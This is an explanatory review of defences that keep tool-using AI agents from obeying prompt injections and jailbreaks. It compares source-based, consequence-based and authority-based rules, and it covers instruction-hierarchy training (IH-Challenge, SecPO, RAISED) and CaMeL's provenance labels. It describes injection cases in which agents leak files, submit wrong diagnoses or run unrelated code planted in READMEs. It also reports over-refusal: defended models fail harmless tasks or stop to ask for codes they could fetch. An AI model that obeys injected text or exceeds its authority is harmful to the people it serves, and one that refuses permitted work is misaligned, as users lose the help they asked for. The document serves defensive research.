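# Should AI agents be trained to judge where an instruction came from or what harm would follow?

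## How tool-using agents are attacked and the two questions a defence can ask

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading text and calling tools that change things outside the conversation. People use such agents to sort mail, pay bills, book travel and write software. To do this work, an agent has to read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and software documentation, and some strangers write text meant to steer the agent.

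Developers can respond in several ways. A source-based defence allows or blocks an action according to where the instruction came from, so it rejects a command in an incoming email because the sender has no authority. A consequence-based defence allows or blocks an action according to what it would cause, regardless of who wanted it. An authority-based defence compares what the action does with what the user authorised. These defences often give the same result. The dispute is about the cases where they differ, and about which works better when an attack arrives by a route, or aims at a harm, that the designers did not foresee.

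### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then either gives a final answer, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a README, the file that explains a software project. The model requests a command to print the file, and from then on the file's contents are part of the model's input.

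Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read at its second step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth, unless the program has compressed the history.

Suppose Ana tells her assistant to read her new mail and pay the electricity bill. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the program appends four messages to the prompt. One is the utility's invoice. Another comes from a sender Ana does not know and contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. The model has to choose its next tool call from an input that contains both Ana's request and the stranger's instructions.

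In OpenAI's interface, each item of the initial prompt has a role tag, which states its source. The roles, from highest to lowest rank, are system, developer, user and assistant. But the model receives role tags in the same sequence of tokens (word fragments) as everything else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, made the same argument at a conference in June 2026. According to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Fogel added that the practical risk has moved from bad answers to chains of real actions.

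### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for attacks on programs that combine a developer's instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. He named it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on then-current architectures.

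In those early examples the attacker typed directly into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in a web page or email that the application later retrieves for someone else.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act on the wishes of someone with no authority over it. It is indirect when the text sits in content the agent reads, and direct when the attacker addresses the model. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, illustrate the direct kind with a customer who tells a service agent to disregard its instructions and explain the company's pricing algorithm. The customer is entitled to ask the agent questions but has no authority to override the developer's instructions.

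A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. People confuse the terms so often that Willison (2024) wrote a post explaining the difference. Because a jailbreak arrives in the user's own message, checking where the instruction came from won't catch it. The user's message is one of the channels, or routes, by which text reaches the agent. Others are tool results, tool descriptions, files, memory, stored skills and other agents.

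### Four cases

Ana's assistant can meet four combinations of source and act. The table shows how each rule, working as intended, would treat them.

| Case | Example | Source-based | Consequence-based | Authority-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted source, harmful act | A stranger's email directs a transfer to the stranger's account | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Untrusted source, harmless act | A stranger's email directs the assistant to star the message | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
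| Trusted source, harmful act | Ana asks for forged arrears notices to send to her tenants | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Untrusted text the user wants followed | The utility's invoice gives an amount and an account number | Blocks, if strict | Allows | Allows, within what Ana delegated |

Most research concerns the stranger's transfer. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, includes a banking scenario in which a user wants a bill paid and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent elsewhere. Any of the rules should stop that transfer if the facts the rule depends on are available.

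Starring a message does Ana no harm, so a defender of the consequence-based view can fairly say that there was nothing to prevent. A defender of the source-based view can reply that a stranger is now steering the agent, and that only an accurate harm estimate would stop the stranger from getting it to make the transfer too. Another reply is that the agent exceeded its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which is about agents that exceed their instructions with no attacker present, locates the damage in lost trust and control, which occurs whether or not any material harm follows.

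The forged notices are the opposite case. Ana is the legitimate user and asked for exactly this, so neither the instruction's origin nor its authorisation gives a reason to stop. Jailbreaks fall into this category, as do careless requests, such as an order to empty a mailbox that holds the only copies of Ana's tax receipts.

The invoice is the hardest case for a source-based defence, because Ana wants the assistant to take the amount and the account number from text that an outsider wrote. Programmers do the same on a larger scale when they tell an agent to install a package by following its README. A strict rule against outside instructions would make the agent useless for this work, but following them exposes it to attack. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions in README files and got a commercial agent to leak private files in up to 85% of trials.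 They also tried 18 detectors, and neither the rule-based nor the model-based ones worked reliably without an unacceptable number of false alarms. A consequence-based check also has trouble here if nobody looks at what a step does. In a trajectory from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Anthropic's Opus model read a README carefully and then ran its setup script without opening the script.

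Attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide which action the agent takes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted user tasks into those that name the action and all its details, those that name the action but leave details to outside content (such as paying a bill from a file), and those that leave the choice of action to outside content (such as doing everything on an online to-do list). With no defence in place, a standard attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of task. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests, such as telling an agent to review email and take whatever action is needed.

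### What each rule must know

The rules are easier to compare as functions. Let *a* be a proposed action, I(*a*) the texts that acted as instructions for it, L(*x*) the source of a text *x*, and S the set of sources with authority. The symbols follow Siu and colleagues, slightly simplified. The source-based rule is:

allow *a* if L(*x*) is in S for every *x* in I(*a*)

Let *w* be the state of the world, D(*a*, *w*) the expected damage from taking the action in that state, and *t* a tolerable level. The consequence-based rule is:

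allow *a* if D(*a*, *w*) ≤ *t*

To apply the source-based rule, a defence has to identify which text in the prompt caused the payment and where that text came from, and both are hard to determine. Siu and colleagues treat I and L as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, because the causes of an action lie inside a neural network's computation. If Ana's assistant summarises her mail and then acts on the summary, L has to trace the summary back to the individual emails. However, the rule requires no knowledge of banking.

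The consequence-based rule does not require knowing where the text came from, but it does require knowing a good deal about the world. A call that sends 240 euros to an account number looks the same whether the account belongs to the utility or to a thief. Li and Zhao (2026) generalise this point in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that the harm in an answer depends only on the output, since disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, while the harm in an action depends on how the authority it exercises relates to the authority the user granted, and on whose instruction the agent was carrying out. They write the authority-based rule as auth(*a*) ⊆ A, meaning that the authority an action exercises must fall within the user's grant, A.

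Their argument rules out any filter that reads only the tool call, but not a consequence-based check that can also look up who owns the account. Li and Zhao go further and claim that the grant and the provenance are absent from what the model reads. That seems too strong, because Ana's request and the role tags are both in the prompt. However, the model has no guarantee that this evidence is complete and genuine.

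Siu and colleagues try to write one definition that respects origin and still allows the invoice. Under it, text from an unauthenticated source may cause an action as long as the action serves the user's objective. But their full definition already requires every action to serve the objective, so the clause about sources can never fail on its own and origin makes no difference. In one of their examples, a recipe website contains a line telling a shopping assistant which payment method to use. They count obedience as a violation because only the user may choose the payment method. But they also stipulate that the purchase serves the user's objective, so the source clause is satisfied.

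### Training and enforcement

A defence that examines either sources or consequences can be trained into the model or built into the surrounding software. To address sources, developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources used to settle conflicts, or have the software label data by source and limit its use. To address consequences, they can train a model to reason about outcomes or add an action gate, which checks a proposed tool call before it runs. OpenAI describes combining training, automated monitoring, sandboxes and user confirmations.

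David C prefers enforcement outside the model, as do Li and Zhao, but for different reasons. David C argues that the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data and that training only adds this distinction on top, so some risk of confusion will remain and designers should limit what the system can do. Li and Zhao argue that the model's input does not contain the user's intent or the permissions the user granted, so training can teach only surface features that tend to accompany attacks. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, describe a working version in which reversible work inside a sandbox runs freely, while actions that reach outside it or cannot be reversed always require permission. But the slides warn that people stop reading permission prompts, and Poireault reports Fogel's observation that lists of pre-approved commands have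 made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

### How researchers score a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent could score zero by refusing every task, so Debenedetti and colleagues also measure the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present and the share it completes correctly under attack. Their environment combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to give 629 test cases. They check the outcomes with ordinary code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

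Over-refusal means declining a harmless request or a legitimate step of a task, so agents that over-refuse complete fewer tasks. Li and Zhao cite results in which models trained against injection failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless agent tasks, before reading any outside text, while the base model without that training failed on 3%.

A defence's measured success also depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive, meaning revised against the defence under test. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results, let through none of the fixed attacks. After six rounds of automated rewriting, guided only by whether earlier attempts had worked, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard also cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model. Nasr and colleagues used far more computing power and, for some tests, had people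 devise attacks. They broke 12 defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, though rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. A low success rate against fixed attacks can also have nothing to do with the defence. With no defence installed, the fixed attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of Ma and colleagues' cases.

None of these measures is quite neutral between the rival views. If all the attacker's goals in a benchmark are damaging, a source-based defence gets no credit for stopping harmless hijacks. A score based on refusals also doesn't detect when an agent finishes Ana's errand with access to her whole account, though it needed only one folder.

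### Unfamiliar channels and unfamiliar harms

A test with an unfamiliar channel delivers the same instruction, aimed at the same harm, by a route the developers did not prepare for. If they trained Ana's assistant on malicious emails, a tester could move the stranger's transfer request, word for word, into a calendar invitation. A test with an unfamiliar harm keeps the route but changes the act. The email might now ask the assistant to change the postal address on Ana's electricity account, which nobody thought to list as dangerous. Adaptive attacks are a different kind of test, since the attacker may rewrite the words while keeping the same channel and harm.

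A clean test of an unfamiliar channel changes only the location of the injected text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) inserts identical text into either a tool's description or the result it returns, keeping the user task and success criterion the same. If the attack had been tuned separately for each location, the wording could have caused a difference in results. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea across 36 locations.

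In principle, a new kind of harm should not affect the source-based rule, which has no term for harm, but the rule fails if L assigns the wrong source to text from a new route. The consequence-based rule ignores origin, so a new route should not affect it, but it fails if D underrates an unfamiliar kind of damage. Cautious defaults help in both cases, but treating every unrecognised channel as untrusted will block instructions in some invoices and READMEs that users want followed, and asking permission for every unrecognised action will interrupt a lot of harmless work. The predictions about new harms and new routes may not hold for a trained model, which may have learned the typical wording of its training attacks instead of either rule.

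## The case for training models to weigh instructions by their source

A model follows the wrong instruction when it writes forbidden content for a user, reveals a developer's secret or obeys a malicious web page. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) attributes many safety failures to this mistake. If that is right, developers can train a single skill, deciding whose instruction to follow, instead of building a defence against each kind of attack.

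A rule based on an instruction's source doesn't need a list of harms. It covers a stranger's request to change the postal address on Ana's electricity account even if no developer thought of address changes, as long as the assistant can tell that a stranger wrote the request.

The other argument is about who decides what a model should do. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike a particular result. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be deciding what is moral for everyone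 who uses them. More intelligent models would not solve this problem, because people disagree about values and intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make. A model told only to be "helpful and safe" would decide for itself what to refuse, leaving people no written rule to debate or amend.

These arguments fit prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because a source-based rule stops Ana's request for forged arrears notices only if a higher-ranking message already prohibits forgery. The Model Spec contains prohibitions that neither developers nor users can override, such as the one on helping to make a bomb. Someone therefore still had to draw up a list of harms. The chain of command keeps that list under people's control and prevents users from setting it aside. Under the Spec, models should also avoid irreversible actions and keep side effects in proportion, which requires some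 judgement about consequences.

### Ranking messages like programs

The instruction hierarchy began as an analogy with operating systems. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. Wallace and colleagues proposed doing the same for messages, ranking the system message first, then the user's messages, then tool results.

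"The Instruction Hierarchy" proposes that models should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are aligned with higher-ranking ones. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should comply because the request is aligned with the developer's purpose. A demand to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned, and so is a question about fluid dynamics, because it has nothing to do with selling cars.

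"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to follow aligned instructions by splitting requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placing the pieces at different ranks, and teaching the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, the model was trained to give the answer it would have given had it never seen them. In principle, a web link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score counted as an aligned instruction, but the training data treated every instruction in a tool result as misaligned, including legitimate ones in an invoice or a README.

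Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way but without the hierarchy data. They deliberately left jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser out of the hierarchy data. The trained model resisted all of these better than the copy did, by up to 34%, which was the first evidence that a learned ranking could extend to attacks absent from training. Describing the ranking in the system message instead worked much less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests, mainly questions about the system message and requests worded like jailbreaks. The team expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

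According to the paper's appendix, the testers put the jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranking source. This weakens the jailbreak result, because a model that only compared ranks would have no reason to resist text there. The model may have learned something about how attacks are worded.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th source, counting down from the system message. Then:

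Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is non-empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing the PIN 2878, the developer requires the word "kiwi" in every reply, the user asks for the PIN, and a tool result contains an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format. The system message permits any reply that omits the PIN, and the developer's instruction narrows the permitted replies to those that also include "kiwi". Following the user's request would leave no permitted reply, so the model disregards it. The JSON instruction conflicts with neither of the instructions already applied, so the model follows it and replies in JSON, including "kiwi" and omitting the PIN.

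Taken literally, this procedure lets a stranger decide anything that higher-ranking sources left open. An email telling Ana's assistant to star a message is compatible with her request to pay the electricity bill, so the assistant should star it. It should even send the stranger money, unless a higher-ranking message forbids this or we read Ana's request as excluding payments she did not mention. Wallace and colleagues had avoided the problem by classing unrelated instructions as misaligned. OpenAI clearly intends models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, and its announcement says so, but the procedure does not test whether an instruction is malicious.

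Guo and colleagues turned the rule into a training set for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. They wanted to avoid three problems: a model can fail a test of how it ranks instructions because the instruction itself was too hard to follow, a language model grading the responses can make mistakes, and a model can score well by refusing everything.

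They therefore kept the tasks simple and graded them with Python code. Some tasks have a single constraint, such as protecting a PIN or avoiding a banned word, and others combine two to six. A third group requires the model to extract something from a message in a strict format, such as the last city named. The conflicting text always comes from the lower-ranking source, so the grader only has to check the higher-ranking instruction and stays valid whatever an attacker writes. An example in the appendix shows why they distrusted judges. The system message allowed only lower-case sentiment labels, while a developer message required a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but the judge ruled in the attacker's favor.

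A second language model, with its safety training removed, writes the conflicting messages during training. It sees the higher-ranking instruction, drafts a message that might get the model being trained to break it, and submits the draft to a tool that runs the current version of that model and reports whether it still followed the instruction. The attacker revises the draft until it stops or uses up its budget, and the final version goes into training. The attacker isn't trained, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

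The remaining tasks penalize the model for refusing harmless requests. In one, the system message protects a secret PIN and a user wants a dummy four-digit PIN for testing. The attacker rewrites this request so that it sounds forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues trained a model without these tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so a developer who tested only attacks would have preferred that model. But its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

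Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The individual tests are more informative because the average mixes familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. Higher scores in the table are better, except in the first row, which gives the attackers' success rate.

| Test | What was new to the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking IH-Challenge tasks | The attacks, which people revised as they went | 36.2% | 11.7% |
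| TensorTrust, developer against user | The data set, though it has similar password tasks | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Human-written conflicts, system against user | The tasks, graded by a language model | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Human-written conflicts, system against developer | The tasks, graded by a language model | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | Agent tasks, with a fixed list of attacks | 0.44 | 1.00 |
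| CyberSecEval 2 | A public test that includes injections in tool results | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who usually competed for a bounty of $510 on each combination of model and task type. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, so their success rate did not fall for lack of effort. It fell further, to 7.1%, when a second copy of the model checked the answers. But the workers attacked the same kinds of task that the model had trained on, so this result shows resistance to new attacks but is little evidence of how the model would handle new situations.

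The injection tests are closer to an agent's work than the sample tasks in the paper's appendix, which all put the attack in a user message, because injections arrive in tool results. Failures fell from 56% to zero on the internal test but by only a quarter on CyberSecEval 2. The internal test also used only fixed attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an adaptive attacker on the IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate started low but kept rising as it trained.

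The training also helped the model resist harmful requests from users. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, without making the model less helpful. The model did get a little worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%.

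### SecPO and the injected diagnosis

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the skill carries over to agents. It improves on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained to follow the prompt and ignore instructions in a separate role for untrusted data. Each Meta-SecAlign training example pairs a good response, which does the user's task, with a bad one, which obeys the injection. Training strengthens the model's preference for the good response while keeping it close to a reference, the undefended model reading the same injected text. Chen and colleagues point out that this reference shows the behaviour the training is meant to remove.

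Their alternative is to use the undefended model reading the text before anyone added the injection. Let *x* be the clean input, *x*′ the injected one, *y*₊ the good response and *y*₋ the bad one. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the undefended model, σ for the logistic function and β for a constant. SecPO minimises −log σ(*m*), where:

*m* = β [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*′) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*′) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ]

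Meta-SecAlign uses the same formula, except that π₀ also reads *x*′. Suppose the undefended model is nine times as likely to give the bad response as the good one when it reads the injection, and a thousand times as likely to give the good one when it does not. Once the model being trained is equally likely to give either response, its odds of giving the good one are nine times those of Meta-SecAlign's reference, so the pressure to improve has already eased. Those odds are still only a thousandth of those of SecPO's reference, so under SecPO the pressure stays high.

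Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model tried up to 240 wordings against the current version of a small Llama model, and they saved the best one. They then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on these attacks. On an instruction-following test with up to 800 attempts per case, attackers beat Meta-SecAlign's method in 93.7% of cases. Training on the stronger attacks alone lowered this to 60.9%, and adding the new formula lowered it to 13.3%.

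None of SecPO's training data came from agents. The 19,157 examples were ordinary requests with accompanying text, such as a request for a program to list prime numbers, with an injection asking for an anagram as well. The tests, however, had the model use tools over many steps. On 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each, attackers succeeded in 8.8% of cases against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. On DTaP-Bench, which has 1,838 fixed but difficult cases, the rates were 7.6%, 45.9% and 50.8%. The defence also carried over to instructions written on images, and it raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90.

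One DTaP case shows the appeal of a source-based defence. The user asks the agent to diagnose a simulated patient by asking questions and ordering tests, and an injected instruction tells it to submit a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Meta-SecAlign complied and reported nonspecific proctitis, while the SecPO model gave the correct answer, second-degree internal haemorrhoids. Because the user had requested a diagnosis, a check on the type of action would not flag the submission, and a check on its consequences would require already having the correct diagnosis. The SecPO model only had to disregard the injected instruction and do the task. Across 481 cases in which the injection was close to the user's task, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time against the SecPO model and 55.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

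The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step. In one, the user wanted the agent to repair a Python environment, and a README contained the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran unrelated code with weak cryptography. The model did both. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks that Chen and colleagues examined, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

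Chen and colleagues assume that the agent receives correct labels for trusted and untrusted text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that once a program tags text as privileged, the model's training increases that text's influence, so a labelling error creates a security vulnerability. Chen and colleagues also distinguish ignoring injected content altogether, which is SecPO's goal, from following an instruction in untrusted data when it agrees with the user's request. The README and invoice examples require the second. Chen and colleagues consider this an open problem because text can be relevant to a task without the user having authorised it.

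### More sources than ranks

Four ranks may be too few, even with perfect labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a coding agent takes guidance from system prompts, stored skills and tool descriptions that deserve different amounts of trust. In a group chat, messages from administrators, moderators and ordinary members all carry the same "user" tag. A research agent may have to weigh sources whose reliability it learns only as it works. Developers fix the role tags when they train the model, so the tags cannot express these distinctions.

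Zhang and colleagues propose that the surrounding program attach a privilege number to each instruction at run time, with a note explaining which numbers take priority. They built a benchmark of 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. In the coding half, a model might receive one instruction to indent with tabs and another, at a different level, to use two spaces. The model has to obey the higher-ranking instruction in each conflict and still write working code.

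Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of thirteen models from early 2026, passed 42.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although the company had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. A single missed instruction fails the whole task, so part of the shortfall reflects the number of instructions to follow. To isolate the effect of levels and conflicts, Zhang and colleagues held the number of winning instructions constant and went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the levels and conflicts increased together, the experiment does not show which caused the drop.

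More reasoning improved results, with GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rising from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at a high setting. But results also depended on the exact privilege values, which would not affect a model that compared only their ranks. When the experimenters shifted the values by up to three without changing their order, five of six models changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, on at least 8% of tasks.

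In all these conflicts, no attacker tried to disguise an instruction, and the program supplied every privilege value. Real agents would have to deal with disguised instructions and work out privilege for themselves at the same time. Training for finer rankings has barely begun. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models on five levels, found no earlier published method that went beyond three or four.

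### When the tool result is right

Training a model to distrust tool results can also make it worse at its job. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has told it to change a password without further help. The website emails a verification code, which the agent can read. The undefended model fetches the code and finishes the task, but after training against injections, the model stops and asks the user for the code.

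Dhouib and colleagues blame the training examples, which repeatedly penalise the model for following directions in tool results and seldom reward it for following legitimate ones. A model can therefore do well in training by using tool results as information and never following the directions in them.

They collected seven harmless tasks of this kind for Google's Gemma-4-12B. The undefended model finished all seven. After training with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, the model failed to finish four, and after ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers it finished none. The team chose or designed these tasks to illustrate the failure and does not claim to know how common it is in practice.

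The remedy, RAISED, has two parts. In the first, a frozen copy of the model writes training exercises, each with a small simulated world, working tools, a user request and a test of success. The prompts steer it towards tasks in which a tool result rightly calls for another step, for example by naming a corrected record after an error. It solves each task, then writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request.

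The second part is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. For each word fragment of a solution, the frozen model has recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next fragment when given the clean text. A second copy, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities, sometimes from the clean text and sometimes from the injected version. Training minimises the sum of KL(*q* ‖ *p*), which measures how far the student's distribution *p* departs from the recorded distribution *q*. Because *q* reflects the legitimate guidance, which appears in both versions, but not the injection, the student can match *q* only by using the guidance and disregarding the injection.

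The table gives the results for Gemma. AgentDyn is a newer set of agent tasks in which outside content often contains instructions the agent needs.

| Training | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

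Both parts of the method contribute. When an existing public data set replaced the self-written exercises, the model completed 55.5% of AgentDyn tasks after self-distillation and 48.6% after training with SecAlign++'s objective. With self-written exercises but no steering towards legitimate guidance, it completed 56.7%, so most of the exercises' benefit came from showing the model tool results that it ought to act on.

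The size of the problem seems to depend on the model. With SecAlign++, Gemma completed about ten fewer of AgentDyn's 60 harmless tasks. However, Dhouib and colleagues found that a Qwen model completed slightly more AgentDyn tasks with SecAlign++ than with no defence, 70.0% against 66.7%. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with Meta-SecAlign on another Qwen model, and SecPO matched its undefended version at 71.7%. Training against injections evidently doesn't always make an agent overcautious.

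RAISED has so far been tested only against fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but it never succeeded against most of the models, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness. The evidence for SecPO's robustness is stronger because its attackers had hundreds of attempts per case.

RAISED also departs from a pure source-based defence. In its exercises, the legitimate guidance and the injection appear in the same tool result under the same role tag, so the student cannot use the tag to decide which to follow. It must be using something else, perhaps how well the text fits the task. Judging by fit could work well against injections whose author never saw the user's request, as in the training exercises. It offers less protection against an attacker who can guess the task and present the malicious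 step as part of it, which is how attackers often got past SecPO.

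## The case for source labels that an attacker cannot forge

A trained model has to decide which text to obey by reading it. The program around the model can record where the text came from, because it fetched the text. When Ana's assistant asks for her new mail, the program calls the mail tool and can record that the reply came from her mailbox and not from Ana. A stranger can write an email that looks like a message from Ana or the developer, but no wording can change that record. Supporters of data tagging conclude that the program should give each piece of data an origin label that the model cannot edit, keep the label with the data as the agent uses it, and apply rules to the labels in ordinary code.

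Computer scientists worked out how to do this for conventional software in the 1970s, under the name information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences an agent, describes the recent defences as extensions of that work. The basic rule is that a value computed from several others inherits all their labels. If L(*x*) is now the set of sources behind a value *x*, then:

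L(f(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)) = L(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₙ)

A summary of four emails carries the labels of all four senders. With these labels, a program also doesn't need to find out which texts acted as instructions for an action. It can treat every text that might have influenced the action as if it had, which is safer but blocks some harmless actions.

### How CaMeL would handle Ana's bill

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A passage quoted in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) credits it with abandoning "the failed strategy of having AI models police themselves". CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but cannot act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou,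 Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's steps.

When Ana asks her assistant to read her new mail and pay the electricity bill, the first model (the planner) receives her request and the tool descriptions but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to fetch the new messages, find the amount and account number in the electricity invoice, and make one payment.

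An interpreter then runs the program step by step. It calls the mail tool and stores the four messages, labeled as untrusted. To find the amount and account number, it passes the messages to the second model, which has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed format, such as a number. The interpreter stores these answers with labels inherited from the messages. The labels also record who may read each value, so that private data does not go to the wrong person.

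Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy, a function that allows or denies the call. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. With S as the set of trusted sources, the policy is:

allow a payment if L(recipient) ∪ L(amount) ⊆ S

If the stranger's email orders a second transfer, nothing happens, because the planner finished the program, which contains only one payment, before either model opened the mail. But the stranger could also pose as the electricity company and get the second model to return the stranger's account number. The program would then send its one payment to the wrong account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem one of control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, and the second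 one of data flow. Splitting the models solves only the control-flow problem. The policy stops the misdirected payment because the account number came from an email.

The real account number came from an email too, so the policy also blocks the payment Ana wants. She could save the company's account number in advance, which would give the recipient a trusted label. But the amount changes with every bill and always arrives in an invoice, so it would still be untrusted, and either the developer has to relax the policy or the assistant has to ask her.

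### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the benchmark's 16 banking tasks three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) ran the 21 Slack tasks. Both tested CaMeL with its policies on and with them off, which leaves only the split between the two models.

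| Tasks and model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT 5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

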